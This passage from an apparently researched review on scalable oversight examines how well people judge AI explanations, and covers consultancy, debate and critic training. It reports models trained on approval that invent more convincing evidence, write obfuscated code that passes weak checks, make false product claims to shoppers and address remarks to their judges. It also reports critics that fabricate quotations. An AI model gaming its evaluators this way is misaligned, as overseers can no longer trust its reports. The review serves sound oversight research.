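When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people judged claims less accurately than they did with no help. Each verdict was either true or false, so the third row means that people agreed with ChatGPT on 87% of the claims it got right and 65% of those it got wrong. Part of that gap arose because some claims are harder than others. People who never saw ChatGPT's verdicts gave the same answer as ChatGPT on 61% of the claims it got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Reading the explanation therefore raised agreement by 26 percentage points where ChatGPT was right and by 14 where it was wrong. People spent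 about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Their most common reasons for agreeing were that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the source, and that they knew nothing about the topic.

At these rates, people reach more correct verdicts with explanations than with Wikipedia paragraphs whenever the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, so a more accurate model would make explanations look even more useful.

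Giving people the evidence as well did not clearly solve the problem. People given both the paragraphs and a wrong explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people given only the paragraphs. The group given both spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they had evidently read the paragraphs. The difference is uncertain with 16 people per group, but it is what one would expect if the explanation influenced how people read the evidence. Giving people arguments for both answers reduced deference. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right.

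Si and colleagues also asked people how they reached their verdicts. Among those who answered correctly despite seeing a single wrong explanation, the most common method, used in 40.7% of cases, was noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called false a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. When Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue against the claim about Neptune, it made an error that is just as easy to catch, writing that the planet's 14 known moons contradicted the claim that it has more than 13.

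Other errors are not visible in the explanation itself. One false claim was that Joe Torre, the former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim stated that he ranked third. The argument was consistent and its conclusion followed from its premises, so only someone who checked a source or already knew the ranking could have told that it was wrong.

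### What happens when the judge can ask questions

A judge who can question the AI has a chance to draw out contradictions that a single paragraph would not reveal. Recchia and colleagues gave the 192 participants in their first study this chance. Each person answered one question on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, and the model's initial answer was wrong on one of the four. (The paper is inconsistent about which model this was, naming GPT-4 in one place and GPT-3.5 in another. Both are now old.)

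Participants first chose an answer and estimated how likely it was to be right. Half of them then read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely, with advice based on methods that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking for particular facts before the answer. They typically spent seven minutes on a question and had no outside sources. At the end they could change their answer and their estimate.

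Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71% of the time. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have scored higher by copying its answer every time. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning proved especially effective, but the offer made no significant difference.

Participants showed some discernment. Talking to the model made them more confident in both its right and wrong answers, but more so in the right ones. Recchia and colleagues measured how far each person's belief shifted towards the model's answer in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The average shift was 1.51 when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 82% in the first case and 69% in the second.

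Their final answers show the same discernment. Each of the 192 participants saw one case in which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer, so 62.5% accepted the wrong one. Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers, which gives a *d′* of roughly 0.6.

Even this modest figure overstates how well people judged the explanations. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had switched to the right answer, arguing for it from the start and never clearly contradicting itself, so a person could be right by deferring to it. Good questioning played no part in another 12. Six people had learned nothing useful, four seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one already knew the answer and one had asked an outside source. In the remaining 40, people had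 drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together an answer from its replies to several questions, or both. Those 40 are about a fifth of the cases in which there was an error to catch.

Reading arguments for both answers made people more cautious. On average, they moved 1.07 towards the model's answer, compared with 1.60 for those who had not read the arguments. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference too small to count as an improvement. The arguments also did not significantly widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones. They may therefore have lowered people's trust in the model in general without helping them see when it was wrong. If that were the whole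 explanation, people should also have rejected more right answers, as Si and colleagues' participants did. Recchia and colleagues did not find this, so it remains unclear whether lower trust fully explains the results.

Catching contradictions may also work only for a limited time. Recchia and colleagues point out that it would probably fail against a model that lies competently, since such a model would avoid contradicting itself. It would fail equally against an honest model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other. If a model has learned a wrong rule of evidence law and applies it every time, it will repeat that rule in different words under cross-examination.

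The highest-scoring questioning in the study improved the model's answers without exposing its errors. To decide on the bonuses, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's questioning on 72 new questions, where it would otherwise have scored 75%. The most successful participant's conversations raised its score to 84.9%. They were unusually long, and Recchia and colleagues think they worked by leading the model to reconsider its first answer. Such questioning can help someone who wants better answers from a cooperative model, but it does not protect an overseer from a model that will not correct itself.

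### What raises trust without raising accuracy

If people cannot check an explanation's content, its form may affect how much they trust it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people who read exam and trivia questions with a model's explanation of its answer to each, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users do not normally see.

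People overestimated how often the models were right. In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with less certain language for less certain answers, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

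People overestimated the models' accuracy partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People used to a more accurate assistant would have overestimated accuracy on this set however carefully they read. The result on length is more reliable because it compares explanations with one another. Better wording improved people's judgments by conveying the model's internal confidence, which they had to take on trust. It helps only if that confidence is a good guide to the truth and the wording reflects it accurately.

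Other changes of style may matter less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that they substantially affected how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. The task did make a difference, as confidence tracked accuracy better on the dataset drawn from a census than on the one about students.

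A more direct test is to give people an explanation for the wrong answer. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from definitely false to definitely true. After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. On average, half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it, written by GPT-3 and selected for quality.

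Wrong verdicts with explanations persuaded people more than bare wrong verdicts did, and deceptive explanations were even more persuasive than honest ones. Honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in word count, reading level or tone, so length cannot explain the gap. The gap may partly be because honest verdicts often confirm what people already think, which leaves little room for their ratings to move. Doing well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind did not reliably protect people. Scores on a similar test also did not predict accuracy in Recchia and colleagues' study.

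One of Danry and colleagues' printed examples casts some doubt on their trivia results. They label as true the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black, and label as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange. If other items had the same kind of mistake, some of the "deceptive" explanations persuaded people because they were correct. The finding that explanations strengthened belief in false headlines does not depend on the trivia, because the headlines were a separate set.

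Participants were partly protected against invalid logic, because they found an explanation less credible when its reasons, even if true, would not have established the verdict. In one explanation, for example, the reasons for believing a headline about a television network's plans to expand were that the network had backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true of a network with no such plans. Similarly, almost nobody fell for the invalid argument in Trouche and colleagues' puzzle about who is looking at whom. Lay people can often judge whether reasons support a conclusion, but they have much more difficulty with false reasons that would support it if true, which a capable model can easily supply.

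### Changed minds as a measure

The largest recent experiments on AI persuasion measured changes in opinion rather than belief in a right or wrong answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The AI systems, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had averaged eight hours of paid research.

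Debaters who were coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place still fell 4.1 points short of it. The gap disappeared when the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, which also reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted the shift in opinion, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Slowing and shortening messages changes more than the number of claims, so this does not prove that the claims persuaded people, but Steyvers and colleagues' result on length is consistent with that explanation.

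In the fourth experiment, conversations with the AI raised an average of 21 pence more for charity from a £1 bonus than conversations on an unrelated topic, while conversations with professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more. The effects on opinion faded, with the AI's shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

Attitude change alone is weak evidence about people's discernment. Policy positions are judgmental matters in Laughlin's sense, with no agreed right answer, and someone who hears good new reasons ought to change her mind. The results show that an AI can shift people's views more effectively than skilled humans can, but not whether the people it persuaded could have told a sound case from an unsound one.

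Some additional analyses by Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to that question. The researchers ran every claim through an automated fact-checker and compared the results with what people thought of their conversation partner. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with changes of opinion. Nobody had asked these people to look for errors, though, so the findings concern what people notice when they are not checking.

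Someone who tried to check every claim would run out of time. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of the AI's 37 claims. Participants in Si and colleagues' study needed two and a half minutes to check one claim, even with the relevant paragraphs already in front of them.

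## What training for human approval does to explanations

Before a lay overseer reads an AI system's explanation, other judges have usually influenced how the system explains things. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to a question, people choose the ones they prefer, and developers train the model to give answers like those. Training requires far more judgments than people can supply, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgments and use it to score the other answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the answers.

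Whether an answer is true affects training only through the judge's rating. A correct, well-supported answer tends to score well, but so does a wrong answer whose error the judge misses, so training makes both more common.

### Why fixed discernment is not enough

Take judge B again, who accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Suppose the model has the wrong answer to a question and writes five different explanations for it. If her verdicts on the five are independent, she rejects them all with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore

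1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

For five explanations of a right answer, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. She is as discerning as before, but she now approves an explanation for almost every question. If the model answers 75% of the questions correctly, the share of right answers among those she approves falls from 86% to 76%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the judge knows nothing about a topic and accepts anything fluent about it, the five explanations pass or fail together, and the probability stays at 40%. Her verdicts might also be random, so that she would reject tomorrow what she accepted today. The model could then learn nothing from them, because an explanation that passed once would have no better chance the next time. Selection has a lasting effect when some wrong explanations reliably pass and others reliably fail. The model can then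 learn what the successful ones have in common, such as an invented statistic, and use it on questions that nobody has judged. Training also involves many thousands of attempts, so it can find weaknesses in her judgment that five attempts would probably miss.

### Wrong answers that convinced more people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided the first direct evidence of this effect on human judges. Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer two-option reading questions from QuALITY and another to write programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide. For the programs, ten students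 of computing or electronics had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. These students knew Python well, so they were not laypeople. Wen and colleagues had dismissed candidates who blindly agreed with the model in a trial round, so the remaining readers were probably less deferential than most people.

Training used automatic scores in place of human approval. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about these stories, and a general one trained on the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. This score matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students' verdicts matched one another. The results,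 in percent, were as follows.

| | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in false acceptance as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and the relative rise was about 60% for both. People approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, by 6.0 and 9.4 points on the two reading versions and 14.3 points on programming, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

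The reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. The model's arguments also became more consistent, whereas before training it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In the studies by Si and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues, participants most often caught wrong answers by noticing contradictions. Training for approval can therefore remove the errors that lay judges are best at spotting and leave the others in place.

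After training, the programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and the trained model's program passed 32.6%. The untrained model's program was clearly laid out, and judges saw that it failed to handle one condition. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests for it, and it passed all three.

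Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward and had people judge answers to a subset of the questions. False acceptance rose much less than under the imperfect rewards, which suggests that those rewards caused most of the increase.

The time limits alone cannot explain the increase, since they were the same before and after training. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the limits probably made the increase possible, because nobody can read a whole story carefully in three minutes. With unlimited time, readers would presumably be much less likely to accept a persuasive wrong argument. Wen and colleagues never varied the limits, so their experiment can't show how fast the effect shrinks as judges get more time. Extra time may also help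 lay overseers less, because someone who lacks the knowledge to follow a proof will probably still be unable to follow it after an hour.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward models were not given the story, so they could score only how good an argument sounded. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens of the story, or roughly 400 words. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the full ones and rated 86% to 88% of them as too short to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

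They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but let both models see the whole story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the missing and shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. So the model became more truthful when it had the facts and the reward model could check them.

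*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique first posted online, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software often truncates texts, and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. The second point has some merit, since a scorer that sees an argument but none of the facts is an extreme case of a lay overseer. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model being trained. A lay overseer worries about an AI that knows more than she does, and this model usually couldn't know the answer, so it had little to learn except how to persuade.

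Wen and colleagues' reading figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training increases false acceptance. But the critique doesn't show that the increase would disappear, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. At 72% accuracy, 28% of the answers are still wrong, and people might accept those more readily than they accepted wrong answers before training. The critique affects the programming result less. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

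### Feedback after the consequences

In a later experiment, reported in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot advise shoppers on three products, such as televisions. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, while the shopper knew only what she needed, for example a screen with 8K resolution. After training on ratings given at the end of the conversation, the chatbot would claim that a television had 8K resolution when the table showed that it did not.

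Liang and colleagues trace the problem to what a rating measures. Let *s* be the facts about the products, *a* the shopper's decision and *U*(*s*, *a*) how well that decision serves her. In simplified form, a rating at the end of the conversation reflects

Σ *b*(*s* | conversation) × *U*(*s*, *a*),

where *b* is what the shopper believes after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot can raise this sum by changing her beliefs, even if her decision turns out badly. Their remedy, hindsight simulation, is to simulate the decision and its outcome and show both to the evaluator before she gives a rating. The rating then reflects

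Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *a*),

where *P* comes from a simulator that doesn't take the chatbot's claims into account. The chatbot can now improve its rating only by leading the shopper to a better decision.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper, the evaluator and the simulator during training, so the training used no human feedback. Liang and colleagues scored each decision at 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked what she needed. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid, so someone who spent $1,500 when a suitable television cost $1,000 scored 0.67. With one of the chatbots, training on immediate ratings brought the simulated shoppers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average decision score was −0.71. After training with simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the decision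 score was 0.18.

Then 200 people tried two finished chatbots, 100 with each. They asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something learned whether it met their requirement and could return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
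| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows that people were at first about equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one had led them to decisions that were on average worse than buying nothing. Among users of that chatbot, a person's first rating did not correlate significantly with how good the decision was. The shoppers couldn't inspect the products, however, so the study doesn't measure how well people check when they can.

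The effects of training in the shop also carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on a test of recognising false answers fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings, and reached 58% after training with simulated hindsight.

Hindsight simulation is limited by the quality of the simulator. Liang and colleagues found that a weaker simulator, the chatbot's own underlying model, still gave a positive decision score of 0.12. They argue that a simulator's mistakes do not reward deception, because they don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper. But they can still reward wrong advice. In the shop, the table of features determines whether a product is suitable. But if an adviser wrongly says that a contract will stand up in court, a simulator that shares the adviser's misunderstanding of the law will show the client winning.

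The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after *N* steps, the error in comparing two courses of action is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ),

where *r*max and *r*min are the best and worst outcomes possible in one step, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If outcomes range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 0.4 after 30 steps. If γ is 0.99, so that distant consequences count for much more, it only falls from 99 to about 73. A security flaw that nobody exploits for years could easily fall outside the simulated period.

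### Training against a critic

Another remedy is to train a critic alongside the model, with an incentive to point out errors the judge would miss. Khan and colleagues had already selected debaters for persuasiveness but had not trained them this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on competition-style mathematics problems. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

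The judge was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed while a stronger model from the same family was trained. In the first condition, the stronger model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judgments in its favour. In the second, the same model also wrote a short critique of the solution, and its reward as critic was one minus its reward as solver. A third condition let the solver write a rebuttal.

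Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, known as the Matthews correlation coefficient. With *p* the share of right answers, *H* and *F* the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong ones, and *q* the share of all answers accepted, it equals

(*H* − *F*) × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))].

The score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Judge B scores about 0.38 when three quarters of the answers are right.

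Without a critic, the judge became steadily less reliable. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics overstate its certainty. They consider the stability more important, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

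The solver trained without a critic also began to write for the judge instead of working on the problem. It added remarks about how its solution should be received, authoritative language, and unjustified shortcuts. The remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

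The solver that faced a critic did not develop this behaviour, although it still took shortcuts. The critic pointed out missing steps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did so, because its reward depended on the solver losing. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They kept critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also leaves little room to explain a subtle error.

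*Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a similar experiment. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to easier problems. The model could already solve most of them, they say, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the two experiments also used different models.

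Kenton and colleagues then weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge lost reliability fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could also reply. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a critique alone. The critic produced fabricated quotations and accusations that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge often accepted the critic's claims when there was no rebuttal, but gave more weight to the mathematics when there was one.

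In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) concluded that a critic may help only if the judge treats the critic's claims as something to check. They trained neither the critic nor the judge in the tests that led to this conclusion. They also found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A critic that can identify correct solutions may still be poor at persuading a judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the right answers to train a critic, which became reasonably good at classifying solutions as right or wrong. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, and they suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict. Two simpler remedies also failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up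 the exploitation, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

In a result that bears on the independence assumption, a model was trained on a fifth of the problems, and its skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all sorts of problems, while mathematical methods are more specific. If so, a model trained on a few questions where a judge is easy to fool could learn to fool her on many others.

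These results come from language-model judges, and people might do better or worse. A person might become suspicious of remarks addressed to her, particularly after seeing them in several solutions, whereas the fixed judge could not learn from earlier cases. But the normal judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, and most laypeople could solve hardly any. The weakened judge, which accepted the critic's fabrications, is probably the closer comparison. Mathematics also gives a judge definite steps to check, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on questions without such steps.

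## Whether a second AI arguing the other side helps

A judge who questions a single AI has to think of the damaging questions herself. In a debate, a second AI that knows as much as the first can raise them for her, and it wins if she rejects the first AI's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this protocol in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than the people who supervise them. They assume that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If so, an AI that makes a false claim will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes it, and training AIs to win debates should teach them to tell the truth, even about questions the judge could not have answered.

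### How an opponent narrows the question

Suppose the trustee of a charity wants to know how much it spent on travel last year. There are 1,024 receipts, and she has time to read one. One AI answers £412,000 and another answers £398,000. If each only explained its accounting, she would have two persuasive explanations and no way to choose between them.

The second AI can instead ask the first to split its total between the first 512 receipts and the rest. The trustee checks that the two figures add up to £412,000. If that total is wrong, at least one of the figures must be wrong, and the second AI can identify which because it has added up the receipts. It then asks the first AI to split that figure. The first AI can move the false £14,000 from one half to the other, but it cannot remove it without changing its total. After ten splits, it has stated an amount for a single receipt. It might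 claim £14,300 for a £300 hotel bill, which the trustee can read.

If the first AI's total was right, it can give a true figure at every split, and the last receipt will match. But one matching receipt is weak evidence about the other 1,023. The trustee can conclude that the total is right only if she assumes that the second AI looked for an error and would have led her to it. A debate can therefore demonstrate to her that a claim is false, but it gives only indirect support to a claim that survives, like the support Goldman's novice gets when one expert fails to rebut another. If she checked one receipt at random, she would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false hotel bill. A competent opponent that wants to win raises that chance to nearly 1, and a careless or colluding opponent may lower it to zero.

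Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule only on a small question they could check directly, and to vote against any debater they caught lying. Experiments with people have mostly used looser rules, under which judges read the whole exchange and pick the answer they find more likely, and experimenters assign the debaters their answers. Many questions also can't be settled by a single piece of evidence such as a receipt, and some false arguments are so long that neither side can point to the faulty step.

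### Debates between people

In two early studies, short debates did not significantly improve people's accuracy on hard reading-comprehension questions (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). The judges had 90 seconds with a story from QuALITY and also read arguments for the competing answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, suspected that the format was part of the reason. The debaters never had to defend their arguments against sustained criticism, the judges could not question them, and skimming the story may have taught the judges as much as the arguments did.

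In their own experiment, the judge saw nothing of the story except what the debaters quoted. She could question both sides after each round, and she decided when to stop. The 19 participants, who served as both judges and debaters, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Each debater could write 750 characters per round, up to 250 of them verified quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. The judge's score was

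log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who stood at 80% would have to reach about 83% to make one more round worthwhile. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped at once would score −1.

Michael and colleagues also ran sessions in which GPT-4 took the part of the debaters or the consultant. The judges were people throughout.

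| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Right verdicts (%) | 84 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New characters quoted per round | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and debates took fewer rounds. The accuracy difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and the test assumes independent sessions, although the same people judged many of them. The researchers also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the first debates, so the conditions differed in more than the protocol.

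The scores suggest that consultancy did more harm than its 74% accuracy implies. Judges working with human consultants scored worse on average than someone who refused to choose. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 of the shortfall, and removing it still leaves an average of about −1.04. People who are right three times in four can score that badly only if they are sometimes very confident in a wrong answer. When the consultant defended a false answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time.

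With GPT-4, by contrast, the researchers found no significant difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater. More than a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters, and judges rated it much worse at answering its opponent. It was also unconvincing as a consultant when it defended a wrong answer. Judges chose the right answer in 87% of those sessions, compared with 74% of the sessions in which it defended the right one.

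Michael and colleagues conclude that skill improves debate and worsens consultancy. They base this on judges' accuracy, which rises from 78% to 84% in debate when people replace GPT-4 but falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. The pattern fits the theory, but neither AI condition differed significantly from either human one. Replacing GPT-4 with students from a debate team also changes more than skill. A better test would use one kind of debater and vary how persuasive it is.

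### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues ran such a test with AI debaters. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write several versions of each argument and had another model pick the most convincing one. In the main human experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions at a time, and 21 paid judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions about stories they could not read. Debates and consultancies had the same total word limit, so any advantage for debate could not come from giving judges more to read.

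Judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. On a separate set of questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong about 40% of the time. The advantage of debate was significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the AIs (p = 0.048). Accuracy in debates was the same whether or not judges could question the debaters. Judges also had a fair idea of which verdicts to trust. When they read finished debate transcripts, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

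The evidence about persuasiveness comes mainly from language-model judges. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 versions of AI debaters, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and gave each a rating like those of chess players. If one debater's rating is *D* points above another's, its probability of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Across several language-model judges, GPT-4 Turbo had a debate rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60. The 201-point gap corresponds to GPT-4 Turbo winning about 76% of debates between the two, averaged over which answer each model argues for.

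They then rated each debater separately on its arguments for right answers and for wrong ones. When two copies of one model debate, the judge's accuracy depends on the gap between those two ratings, so she does better only if the model improves more at arguing for the truth than for falsehoods. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models did have a wider gap. In consultancy, however, selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

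The evidence that persuasive debaters help is weaker for human judges. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were right less often when the debaters were weaker models than when they were GPT-4 Turbo, but the questions also differed, which may explain some of the gap. The two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, did about equally well with people although their ratings were 139 points apart. People and language models are evidently not persuaded by the same things, so a rise in ratings awarded by a model may not carry over to people.

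The advantage of arguing for the truth also depends on the hidden story. The debater on the right side can usually quote passages that support the right answer and others that contradict the wrong one. The judge can trust that a marked quotation is real, so a decisive passage serves the same purpose as the hotel bill. A debater on the wrong side must rely on passages that look helpful out of context. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model may know things that no document states and no tool can verify, and that their method might not work in such cases. Their debaters also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, although the researchers reworded the instructions to reduce this.

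The experiment also does not show that debate is the most accurate way to use a current model. A language model that could read the story answered 92.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 88% for people judging debates. Trusting the model completely, as in the imaginary OpenTrust protocol, might therefore have been slightly more accurate here than listening to both sides.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

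Both research teams looked for the causes of judges' wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues had about 25 wrong verdicts in each of the two human conditions, and Khan and colleagues had 161 in all. A wrong verdict could have several causes. The percentages with each cause were as follows.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
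| Judge could not get key evidence from a consultant who was wrong | 52 | – | 74 | – |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
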